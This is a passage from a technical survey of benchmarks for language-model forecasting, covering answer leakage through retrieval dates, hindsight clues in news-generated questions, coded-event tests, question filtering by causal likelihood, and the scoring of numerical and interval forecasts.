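A backtest on a question that was open for weeks has to pick the days on which the model forecasts. Halawi and colleagues used up to five for each question. They call them retrieval dates, because the system can retrieve only articles published by then. Retrieval date number k, for k from 1 to 5, is

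begin date + (close date − begin date − 1)^(k/5),

with the time between dates counted in days. Take a question that opens on 1 March and closes 32 days later, on 2 April. The added number of days is 31^(k/5), which is about 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31. The model therefore forecasts on 3, 5, 9 and 17 March and on 1 April. The dates are close together at first because users are most active soon after a question opens, and because some close dates are set long after the question is likely to be settled.

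If the event happens on 11 March, the model forecasts only on the first three of the five dates. On average, the researchers kept 86% of the dates. They averaged the Brier scores within each question first and then across questions, so a question with three forecasts counts as much as one with five.

It might seem neater to give every question five forecasts by spreading the dates between its opening and its resolution. But this would leak the answer. For the question that resolved on 11 March, the formula would then add 9^(k/5) days, and the fifth date would be 10 March, the day before the event. If the event never happened, the fifth date would still be 1 April. As with the Starship question, an early end can only mean Yes, so a fifth forecast date three weeks before the deadline would reveal the answer. A system trained on such data could learn the pattern without learning anything about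 the world. The schedule that Halawi and colleagues used depends only on the begin and close dates, which every user of the platform could see. (It cannot help with questions that are in the dataset only because they resolved early, which Paleka and colleagues put at 3.8% or more.)

The schedule also affects comparisons with Autocast. The crowd was right 77.0% of the time on Halawi and colleagues' questions and 92.4% of the time on Autocast. Halawi and colleagues take this as evidence that their questions are harder, and so regard their system's 71.5% as a clear advance on the earlier 67.9% on Autocast. Their questions may well be harder, but their crowd figure averages forecasts from throughout each question's life, while Autocast's comes from the very end. Some of the fall in the gap between machine and crowd, from about 25 points to 5.5, must be due to this change in timing.

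### Where the system beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues also found a subset of forecasts on which their system did better than the crowd. On the validation questions, which they used for tuning, the system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, when the forecast was one of the first three, and when the search had found at least five relevant articles. When they applied all three conditions to the test set, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247.

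Halawi and colleagues chose the conditions using separate questions, which was good practice because it prevented a search through the test results for a flattering subset. The forecasts that met the conditions make up 22% of the total. The lead on them is still small, and neither forecaster did much better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.250. Halawi and colleagues call the lead significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about 2, and they say their standard errors are probably too small.

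The first condition also makes the subset hard for the crowd by design, since even a well-calibrated crowd can expect a Brier score of 0.21 to 0.25 on forecasts in that range. Applying the condition also requires a crowd forecast. The result therefore supports using the system as a second opinion when a crowd is undecided, but it is little evidence for replacing the crowd. The averaged forecast in the table was slightly better than the crowd alone, which also supports using the system alongside the crowd, provided that the system was not simply finding the crowd's forecasts in its searches.

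### Entering models in live tournaments

Other researchers tested models on questions that were still open. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 participants. GPT-4 could not search the web, but it received the background text and resolution criteria that Metaculus gave its users. For some questions, it also received the crowd's median forecast. Schoenegger and Park compared GPT-4's answer with the crowd's median at the end of the same day.

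GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20 and the crowd had 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. That gap is convincing even in a small sample. The finding that GPT-4 was not significantly better than always answering 50% is less conclusive. With 23 questions, the standard error of GPT-4's score is about 0.04, so its true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28. The effective sample is also smaller than 23, because two of the questions asked who would be leading Gabon at the end of September, one naming General Brice Oligui Nguema and the other Albert Ondo Ossa, and at most one of them could resolve Yes.

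Schoenegger and Park suggested that a single model was at a disadvantage against a crowd, whose errors partly cancel out. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a crowd of twelve models. Each model was asked 31 yes-or-no questions from the next Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each question was put to each model three times within 48 hours of opening. The median of all the models' answers scored 0.20 and the median of the human crowd scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85).

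Schoenegger and colleagues ran an equivalence test because failing to find a difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good. Such a test checks whether the data can rule out a gap larger than a chosen size. Theirs ruled out gaps of more than 0.081, a margin they warn is quite wide. The bare GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues tested trailed its crowd by 0.059, a gap small enough to count as equivalence under that margin.

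GPT-4 scored 0.20 in the first study's tournament, and the twelve models scored 0.20 in the second. The human score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19, so the models nearly matched it without improving on the earlier result. The two tournaments used different questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

Timing may be part of the reason. For forecasts the models made on a question's first day, the researchers used the human median from the end of the second day, when few users would have done much research. The 925 people include everyone who made at least one forecast during the tournament, so each early median probably came from far fewer. In the previous tournament, which had 843 participants, a typical question had 37 forecasters when Schoenegger and Park recorded the median.

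Combining the models did not clearly help either. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, and it was one of only three models out of the twelve that beat the combined forecast. A crowd's best members normally beat it, but using the crowd means nobody has to know beforehand which member is best. The models also overestimated the chance of Yes, with an average forecast of 57% when 45% of the questions resolved Yes. Taking the median does not remove a bias that most of the models share.

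In a second experiment on the same questions, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did slightly better than the revised forecasts, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares later models with top forecasters on a larger sample, 464 questions from two quarters of a Metaculus tournament. Having 15 times as many questions as the silicon crowd study cuts the standard error to about a quarter. In Li and colleagues' summary, the gap between models and top forecasters narrowed but did not close.

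### Three thousand questions from Polymarket

In 2026, Li and colleagues made a much larger benchmark, Resolved Market Forecasting, from Polymarket alone. It is a sample of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 that the market had resolved. Half resolved by the end of 2024 and half after the middle of 2025. The six models received only the question, with no news or market price.

On the later half, a constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.216, which implies the answers split roughly 32% to 68%. The four Claude models improved on that score by 11 to 15%. The larger of two Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.210, too close to the constant forecast's score to distinguish the two.

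Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones. Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, a small but statistically significant difference. Li and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not produce better forecasts among leading models, but their test is too narrow to support this. The models saw only a one-line question, so the test did not measure how well they find or weigh evidence. This matters because most of the advantage that Halawi and colleagues' system had over a bare model came from articles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that internet access might change the result. The test also had no market prices, so it could not measure how far the models were from the crowd.

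The models' training data could have covered some of the later questions. Li and colleagues count every question that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as later than the Claude models' cutoffs, but they list cutoffs of July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. By their counts, only 664 of the 1,152 later questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered resolved after its cutoff. The listed dates are doubtful, since they put Sonnet 4.6's release in December 2025, a month before its training data end.

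The possibility that models had learned some answers in training seems to have made little difference to the scores. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than the other Claude models on the later questions. All four scored slightly worse on the questions from before 2025, whose answers they could have learned, than on the later ones. The earlier questions were split more evenly between Yes and No, which worsens everyone's Brier score, but strong recall of the answers would have outweighed that. Most Polymarket questions are probably too obscure for a model to have memorized.

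### What platform users like to ask about

People write platform questions about what interests them, and the platforms attract different people. Paleka and colleagues observe that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sports, and that Manifold has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" All the markets overrepresent events in the United States. About half of the Polymarket questions collected for ForecastBench were about sports, compared with 2% of the Metaculus questions. Health and biology made up 10% of the Metaculus questions and 0.3% of the Polymarket ones.

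The mix of topics matters because models forecast some topics better than others. Halawi and colleagues' system almost matched the crowd on sports (0.175 against 0.171) but was far behind on arts and recreation (0.221 against 0.146). The same system would have looked closer to human level on a benchmark with more sports questions. They warn that the sample for each topic is small, so the exact figures could be noise.

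A large question set can still have few questions on the topics a reader cares about. Of the 1,502 later questions in Resolved Market Forecasting, 243 are about sports, 178 about cryptocurrency, 115 about the weather and only 98 about politics or geopolitics. Half of the set is in a category called "other".

The mix of questions also changes over time. In Autocast, questions on social topics, including Covid-19, rose from 12.6% of the training set to 28.2% of the test set. In the data of Halawi and colleagues, Polymarket supplied 2% of the training questions and 33% of the test questions. A test should include such changes because real forecasters face them, but they make it hard to tell whether a higher score on a newer set comes from a better model or easier topics.

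All these sets are also skewed towards the near future, because test questions must already have resolved and, in a backtest, must have opened after the model's training cutoff. In the data of Halawi and colleagues, questions were scheduled to stay open for about 70 days on average and resolved after an average of 42. Autocast includes questions about events decades away, but none of them are in its test set.

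### Why the sets expire

Platform questions go out of date just as ForecastQA's did. Autocast's last test questions resolved in mid-2022. By November 2023, OpenAI was offering a version of GPT-4 with a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, so Autocast could no longer test it. Halawi and colleagues' questions, which start in June 2023, could still test that version, but not its successors.

Yan and colleagues used T5 to forecast and left out newer models, although they thought these might do better. Jin and colleagues had also left out a newer model, RoBERTa.

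Zou and colleagues planned to keep adding questions to Autocast, and the supply of new questions was growing fast enough to double the total in two years. New questions make the benchmark a valid test of forecasting again, but scores on them can't be compared directly with scores on the old ones. To compare an old model with a new one, a researcher has to run both on the new questions. Without retrieval, the old model then has to forecast from knowledge that is several years out of date.

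The platforms also supply fewer usable questions than their size suggests. Halawi and colleagues ended up with 914 test questions, about 2% of what they collected, from roughly eight months of activity on five sites. Paleka and colleagues note that developers now release models sooner after their knowledge cutoffs. If a model comes out three months after its cutoff, a backtest on the day of release can use only questions that opened and resolved within those three months.

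## Can forecasting questions be generated from the news?

Forecasting platforms supply few usable questions, mostly on subjects that interest their users. Newspapers report new events every day in many more fields, and a language model can turn a report into a question within seconds. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) compared the two sources in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, where they read 50 of the raw questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected and judged only 28% to be well defined. The usable questions from before October 2022 averaged 26 a month, too few to show how a model's accuracy changes from month to month.

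The language model writes questions about events that articles have already reported, as ForecastQA's crowdworkers did by hand. Most of the problems with both kinds of dataset arise because the questions are written from articles that give the outcome.

In *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) built TLB-forecast, an early set of automatically generated forecasting questions. They took groups of articles that each followed one Middle East news story for up to a month, withheld the last day's articles, and had GPT-3.5 write questions from them. This produced 6,604 questions with four options each. For the wrong options, GPT-3.5 was told to give a plausible misreading of the article, something from an article with a different date, and something made up.

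News helped far more here than on ForecastQA. The open model Llama-2-13B scored 29.2% without articles, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 59.2% with them. GPT-4, which could read the whole story up to the hidden day, scored 72.0%. But some questions required very little forecasting. One asked how the international community would respond after 17 April 2019 to Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, and the correct option was that it would condemn the annexation. Earlier articles in the same story reported that France, Germany, Britain and Russia had condemned the American decision to recognize it, so a reader only had to assume that these governments had not changed their minds.

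### How Daily Oracle writes its questions

Dai and colleagues adapted the prompts from TLB-forecast for Daily Oracle, a benchmark that covers general news and adds questions every day. It uses articles from mainstream American outlets such as CNN, Forbes and NPR. Each day a program selects three articles at random and three from the most heavily covered stories, then turns them into questions in four steps.

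1. A language model summarizes the article and states the new event it reports. The program drops articles that report nothing new, such as opinion pieces about older events.
2. A stronger model writes two true/false questions and two multiple-choice questions about the event. Its instructions are to make the answer to the first true/false question "Yes" and the answer to the second "No".
3. The stronger model writes three wrong options for each multiple-choice question.
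4. The first model scores every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, and the program keeps those with at least 13 of the 14 points.

The criteria require that the article support the answer and that nobody could have been certain of it before publication. The question must be objective, have a clear date, be something the public would care about, and contain no information first released in the article. Its wording must not make the answer obvious. A question that scores zero on any criterion can reach only 12 points, so the threshold is strict if the model scores correctly.

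Six articles a day can yield up to 24 questions, of which an average of 17.2 are kept. The set that Dai and colleagues analyzed has 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from 2020 to 2024, in total about three times as many as ForecastQA has.

They also had four people score 60 questions on the same criteria. The people's combined verdict on whether to accept a question matched the language model's 85% of the time, but individual raters often disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree at the level of chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, averaged 0.26. It was only 0.02 for whether anyone could have been certain of the answer before publication. Kappa was also low for correctness, at 0.11, but probably because it can be low when nearly all the scores are the same. People and model matched on 97% of questions for that criterion. Still, the check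 gives little reason to trust the scores for certainty before publication, which is the criterion that separates a forecasting question from a quiz question.

### What the decline over time measures

Dai and colleagues tested eight models with no articles (closed-book), with five older articles found by a search program, and with the source article. Closed-book accuracy fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end on true/false questions, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple choice. These are declines of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points, which Dai and colleagues report relative to the starting level, as 21.55% and 11.33%.

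Part of the drop in true/false accuracy comes from refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong answers. Two Mistral models refused 10 to 30% of the true/false questions, more often for later events. Between 2020 and 2024, yearly average true/false accuracy fell by 11.9 points across all eight models and by 9.5 points across the other six.

The table shows closed-book accuracy on multiple-choice questions for five of the models.

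| | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

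Each model stays the same throughout the test, so the declines in these rows don't show models getting worse at forecasting. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 52 of the 60 months come before the knowledge cutoff, so most of its score measures memory. For GPT-3.5, 39 months come after the cutoff, and for the later ones it has to forecast from information up to three years old. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.23% a year before its cutoff and 18.54% a year afterwards, as expected when a model has to predict answers it can no longer remember. The decline therefore measures how quickly a model's stored knowledge becomes less useful. This can help someone decide when to replace a model, but it doesn't show how well any of these models forecasts.

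The decline before the cutoff needs another explanation. Gemma-2-2B lost more than five points between 2021 and 2023, although its training data run to mid-2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contain less text about recent events than about older ones. When models could read the source article, accuracy was around 90%, but for most it still fell slightly over time. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the models' outdated representations of language and the world. But the later questions may be harder, or more of them may be flawed, which would lower scores in all three tests. Having people answer a sample of questions from each year, with the source articles available, could settle this.

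Retrieval gave mixed results. Mixtral-8x7B, the larger of the Mistral models, improved as it received more recent articles. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieval than without it. Claude's training data already covered many of the events, so articles about earlier stages of a story may mostly have interfered with its answers.

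In one example, retrieval worked as intended, but the listed answer was based on what Uber and Lyft threatened to do rather than on what they did. The question asked how they would respond if Minnesota's proposed pay rules for drivers became law by May 2024. Without articles, Mixtral predicted that they would reduce their services. With articles, including one from 2023 in which Uber threatened to cut most of its service, it gave the listed answer, that they would plan to leave the market. The question's source article reported the companies' threats and came out before the proposal had reached its committee hearing.

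### Questions that need no forecast

Another of Daily Oracle's published examples asks how many US states the path of totality would cross during the solar eclipse of 8 April 2024. Astronomers can calculate the path years ahead, so the source article could give the answer in February, two months before the eclipse. The question should have scored zero on certainty before publication, which would have left it with at most 12 points. The language model that did the scoring must have missed this, so the question passed despite the strict threshold.

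*QuantSightBench* (2026) has a filter for this kind of flaw. It contains 1,000 numerical questions from news published between September 2025 and January 2026, and its pipeline removes questions that a model could answer by simple calculation or by recalling a fact from the available context. A language model applying such a filter can still make mistakes, but it is at least instructed to look for the flaw.

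Some other examples do concern the future but reveal part of the answer. One asks how much Apple's share price would be "up" for the year by the end of June 2024. The wording rules out a fall, which a real forecaster would have had to consider, and one of the four options is a rise of 149.5%. Dai and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are less likely to happen than the true answer, and offer this as one reason why models beat chance by more on multiple-choice questions than on true/false ones.

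### How hindsight gets into the wording

Paleka and colleagues tested how much of Daily Oracle a model could answer from the wording alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small BERT-like language model from 2021, on earlier questions and their answers, then tested it on later ones. It received no news articles, and its original training data predated the events. They report accuracy above 80% on the true/false questions, which they had balanced so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. In the appendix, they report up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

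DeBERTa did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its best year in the table above, although only Claude could recall many of the events from its training data. This does not prove that Claude used the same shortcuts, because it had not been trained on thousands of Daily Oracle questions. But it does mean that a high score on Daily Oracle is no evidence of forecasting, especially for a system trained on similar questions.

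Paleka and colleagues reduced the problem but did not eliminate it when they rebuilt the pipeline with a newer model, DeepSeek V3, and better prompts. DeBERTa's accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%, still 30 points above chance. On yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%, it scored 55% on those from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

In their examples, some of the clues come from oddly exact details. One question asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Another asks whether a recall of apple juice would grow to a total of 133,500 cases. Before the event, nobody had a reason to pick that street or that number. Someone who knew how the questions were made would reason that such details must come from a news report and answer Yes to both, while anyone else would answer No and be wrong.

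Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. The questions about the eclipse and Apple's share price are exceptions. The researchers call this judgment subjective and ask for better measures, and a stricter or more lenient reader could reach quite a different percentage. The classifier result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of a question.

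Like ForecastQA, Daily Oracle inherits the news's slant towards things that happened, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A school closure in Nevada can become a question, but hardly anyone reports that schools in Washington stayed open. The same slant can remove whole subjects. If a company shuts down early in 2025, few later articles mention it, so the program is unlikely to generate a question about its revenue in the third quarter of that year. Yet a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the right answer would have been zero.

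Writing one "Yes" and one "No" question for each article stops a forecaster from scoring well by always answering Yes, but it does not make the questions natural. DeBERTa's result on balanced answers shows that the wording still distinguishes "Yes" questions from "No" questions. One published "No" question was whether the key witness in the New York hush money trial would be someone other than Michael Cohen. The writer seems to have started from the true answer and negated it with "someone other than", and a classifier could learn to recognize such phrases.

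The pairs also create a false base rate. Take the question about Omira Street and a "No" question about some equally unlikely event. A sensible forecaster might give each a 1% chance. One happens and the other does not, so the forecaster's Brier score is

(0.99² + 0.01²)/2 ≈ 0.49,

almost twice as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50% to both. In reality, hardly any events this specific happen, but half of those in the dataset do. A model can therefore improve its score by learning how the questions were made and ignoring how rare the events are.

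Removing the multiple-choice options would at least remove the clues they contain. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead generates questions from the news with short free-text answers, though these are harder to mark.

### Predicting coded events between countries

Another way to avoid clues in the wording is to word every question the same way. In *MIRAI*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) returned to the coded records of GDELT, but tested language-model agents, which can search a database and write small programs to analyze it. Each query names two countries and a date, and the agent has to list the kinds of event that will take place between the countries on that date. For example, it might have to predict Australia's actions towards China on 18 November 2023 from information up to the day before.

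The database covers January to November 2023 and holds 991,759 records of 59,161 distinct events, along with 296,630 news articles. The 705 test queries all come from November. Ye and colleagues marked the agents on an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted codes that were right) with recall (the share of right codes that the agent predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

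An agent that lists four codes, two of them correct, and leaves out one other correct code has a precision of 50%, a recall of 67% and an F1 score of 57%. The table gives GPT-3.5's average F1 score over the full test set, using the more detailed event codes.

| What GPT-3.5 could use | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, immediate answer | 3.5 |
| Nothing, reasoning step by step | 10.5 |
| News articles only | 5.4 |
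| Coded events only | 26.9 |
| Both | 29.6 |

Almost all the improvement came from the coded events. The agent did worse with news alone than when it reasoned without any information. In the Australia example, the agent read about a friendly visit to China and predicted diplomatic cooperation, but Australia's recorded actions that day were disapproval and accusation, as they often had been before. On a smaller set of 100 queries, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 32.8 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 30.0, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

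The agents did best on verbal cooperation, which is the most common type of event, and on material conflict, which tends to continue between the same countries. A forecaster can predict both by expecting recent events to repeat. Ahrabian and colleagues had found that a simple heuristic could beat nine language models on coded events, so a rule that predicts each country pair's most frequent recent event codes would be a useful baseline for MIRAI. The main results compare the agents only with other uses of language models. Scores fell as Ye and colleagues moved the forecast date from 1 day to 90 days before the event, and they recommend the longer horizons as a better test.

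MIRAI's main weakness is its answer key. GDELT's software makes mistakes when it extracts events from news, so Ye and colleagues kept only the test events with at least 100 mentions in a day and five available articles. That left 2,136 of November's 7,385 distinct events. If an agent correctly predicts one of the other 5,249, it is scored as wrong. The selection by news coverage also remains, in a milder form, because every query concerns a day when something widely reported happened between the two countries, so the agent never has to predict that nothing will happen.

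The test month also came before GPT-4 Turbo's training cutoff of December 2023. This gave the model no visible advantage, since GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, scored at least as well.

### Using earlier news to select questions

Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, took questions that Polymarket had resolved in January 2025 and used news to decide which to keep. They argue that a test is unfair if the available articles contain no useful evidence about the answer, so their filter checks for at least one earlier article that strongly supports the correct answer.

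The measure of support is the Causal Intervened Likelihood (CIL). Let Y be the outcome of the question, ŷ the correct answer, and Xᵢ the event reported in article i, with Xᵢ = 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Then

CILᵢ = P(Y = ŷ | do(Xᵢ = 1)) − P(Y = ŷ | do(Xᵢ = 0)).

The "do" means we imagine forcing the event to happen or not, rather than just observing it. One question asks whether the podcaster Joe Rogan would attend the presidential inauguration. If his interview with Donald Trump raised the chance of the right answer from 30% to 80%, the article about it would have a CIL of 0.5.

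Nobody can rerun history without the interview, so Tao and colleagues make two assumptions: a later event cannot cause an earlier one, and an event directly affects only those within a fixed number of days. Writing N for the other events in the period just before the article, this gives

P(Y = ŷ | do(Xᵢ = 1)) = Σₓ P(Y = ŷ | Xᵢ = 1, N = x) P(N = x).

The sum runs over every combination x of those events happening or not happening. Twenty events have about a million combinations (2²⁰), so a language model first merges similar articles into a few summaries, then estimates each probability in the formula. A question stays in the main set if any article has a CIL above 0.7. The main set has 612 questions, and 43 others failed this test.

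This filter requires the correct answer, which a forecaster wouldn't have. If the news pointed clearly towards one result and the opposite happened, there may be no article that supports the correct answer, and the question is removed. If 100 independent events each have an 80% chance and 80 of them happen, a forecast of 80% for every event scores 0.16 and a forecast of 100% scores 0.20. If the filter removed all 20 events that didn't happen, the 80% forecast would score 0.04 and the 100% forecast a perfect 0. PROPHET removes only about 7% of its questions. If the filter removed 7 of those 20 events, the 80% forecast would still score better than the 100% forecast, but the best forecast for the remaining events would be 86%.

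The filter removes few questions, which limits the harm but also suggests that it does little. Each question has about 560 articles on average, and only one has to pass for the question to be kept. With that many estimates from a language model, some will probably exceed 0.7 by mistake.

Tao and colleagues tested the measure by giving a model the 20 articles with the highest CIL for each question. This improved the Brier score by 0.084 on the main set and 0.018 on the rejected questions. The difference shows that the filter separates the two groups, but not that a forecaster could have inferred the answers. The researchers had chosen articles that supported the correct answer, so reading them would tend to help even on a question whose outcome was unpredictable.

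When the models had to find articles themselves, the results were much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.186 without any news and between 0.180 and 0.197 with simple retrieval, depending on the search method. GPT-4o-mini worsened from 0.243 to between 0.272 and 0.303. Letting a model search repeatedly worked better in some cases, and GPT-4.1 improved from 0.216 to 0.184 with one search method. But it averaged only 0.18 search steps per question, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the news, such as the different prompt.

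The answer key also has at least one inconsistency. The paper twice uses the example of whether the total value of cryptocurrencies would pass $4 trillion on 20 January 2025, and gives the answer as Yes in one place and No in the other. Since CIL measures support for the correct answer, a wrong entry would make the filter favor misleading articles. Paleka and colleagues also found that the resolution date alone made at least 10% of the questions in an earlier version of the dataset trivial.

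### Writing the questions before the events

Writing questions before their outcomes are known is the most direct way to keep hindsight out. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, generating questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025 about events due from 15 October to the end of the year. Their system used 2,000 news articles and 500 forecasts of company revenue only to suggest topics, since none of them could contain the answers.

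Agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions and added resolution criteria. They needed web access because models working from memory had proposed outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026. Other agents checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. Examples are whether Bulgaria would receive at least eight new F-16 fighter jets by the end of the year and whether New Zealand would recognize a Palestinian state.

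Of the generated questions, 29.1% resolved Yes, close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus. The system was not instructed to balance Yes and No answers, so this base rate reflects how often the events happened.

In January 2026, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions by searching the web, and Claude Opus 4.5 provided another answer when theirs differed. An expert then checked 100 of the answers and found four errors: two were a wrong Yes or No, and two were for questions that the system should have annulled because nobody could settle them. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. With a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so the advantage over Metaculus is uncertain. Forecasting experts read a sample of 149 questions and accepted only 75%, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting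 and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The forecasts used web research that agents had gathered in late October.

| Forecaster | Source of the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

A constant forecast of the base rate would score about 0.21, so even the weakest model beat it. The stronger model in each family did better, as expected if the test is useful. More research may also have helped. On a random sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received forecasts on three to five related sub-questions, though the improvement could be chance.

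The scores have some minor weaknesses. The agents did their research between 21 and 27 October, when the earliest events could already have happened, so a few of the answers may have been online. Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main judge of the outcomes, and it could make the same mistakes in both roles. For example, it tended to assume that an obscure event had not happened if a quick search found nothing, and it wrongly resolved a question about new American sanctions on Venezuelans. Two Yes or No answers in a sample of 100 were wrong, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain its lead. The models also can't be compared with a crowd forecast, because the questions never appeared on a platform.

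Bosse and colleagues found one pattern that a forecaster could exploit. When a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was nearly always No. A classifier like DeBERTa could learn this from the wording, as it learned the patterns in Daily Oracle. But large institutions are slow, so a forecaster who relied on the pattern would also do well on questions outside the benchmark.

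## How is a forecast marked when the answer is a number or free text?

Most forecasting benchmarks supply the possible answers with the question. This makes marking easy, but it also gives a hint to the forecaster, who only has to rank the answers instead of also thinking of them.

*OpenForecast* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between question formats with the days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In yes-or-no form, the question is whether Russia will withdraw its troops from the border. The forecaster judges one event that someone else has named, and a random guess is right half the time. In multiple-choice form, the question is which of four events will happen: a withdrawal, an invasion, a peace agreement, or Ukraine giving up four eastern regions. A random guess is right 25% of the time, but the invasion is on the list, so a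 forecaster who had never thought of it has to consider it. In open form, the question is what will happen next. The forecaster has to think of the invasion unaided, and a random guess is almost certain to be wrong.

Open questions can contain hints too. Another of their examples is "Where will Russia launch a large-scale offensive?" It has no answer options, but anyone who reads it learns that there will be an offensive, which was the main uncertainty at the time.

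Options written by a language model can also be recognizably false. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on questions about events up to June 2023 and tested it on events from September 2023 onwards. Its accuracy at picking the true event from four options rose from 55.7% to 96.1%. Better forecasting should also have raised its accuracy on short open questions, which have no options, but that fell from 63.0% to 61.5%. The model had probably learned to spot the invented options, as DeBERTa seems to have learned the habits of Daily Oracle's question writer.

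### Distance from the right number

A program can mark answers to numerical questions without needing a list of options. One Autocast question asks for Vladimir Putin's approval rating three months after a potential invasion of Ukraine, and the answer was 83. Zou and colleagues scored such forecasts by their distance from the answer as a share of the allowed range, so a forecast of 70 would have an error of 13% if the range was 0 to 100.

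The best model's average error was only one percentage point lower than that of the smallest T5 model, which had no news articles. The best model had access to articles and had about 20 times as many parameters.

The error depends on the range as well as the forecast, so doubling the range would halve the error. A single number also leaves out the forecaster's confidence. Someone who is sure the rating will be between 65 and 75 and someone who thinks it could be anywhere from 40 to 95 may both answer 70, and they get the same mark.

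### Confidence intervals

Zou and colleagues made IntervalQA to train and test models on stating their uncertainty about numbers, because Autocast had fewer than 1,000 numerical training questions. IntervalQA's questions come from trivia quizzes, reading tests and mathematics problems, so they don't involve forecasting. Their answers range from very small to very large numbers. The paper gives the total as about 30,000 questions, but its appendix lists 41,813, including 32,200 for training.

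For each question, a model gives a best estimate and ten intervals, with confidence levels of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%. If the model is well calibrated, its 80% intervals contain the right answer 80% of the time. To check this for small and large numbers alike, Zou and colleagues sort the questions by the size of the correct answer and divide them into equal bins. The calibration error at confidence level c is

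√[ (1/b) Σᵢ (pᵢ − c)² ],

where b is the number of bins and pᵢ is the share of answers in bin i that fall inside their intervals. The final figure is the average over the ten confidence levels.

If a model's 80% intervals contain 100% of the small answers, 80% of the medium ones and 60% of the large ones, the formula gives an error of about 16 percentage points, even though the intervals contain exactly 80% of the answers overall. The four DeBERTa models that Zou and colleagues trained had errors between 13.5 and 19.1 points, and the largest model had the lowest.

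The calibration error does not measure how wide the intervals are. A forecaster who knows nothing could have perfectly calibrated 80% intervals by giving an infinitely wide interval for a random 80% of the questions and an absurd one that misses the answer for the rest. Zou and colleagues therefore report the typical width separately, which fell from 2,072 for the smallest model to 305 for the largest.

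Sorting by the correct answer can also give an ideal forecaster an error above zero. If answers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the questions give no further clues, the sensible 80% interval is 10 to 90. With ten bins, that interval misses every answer in the lowest and highest bins and contains all the others, which gives an error of 40 points. The effect on IntervalQA should be much smaller because the wording usually suggests how large the answer is, but even an ideal forecaster would probably not score zero.

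### Quantile forecasts

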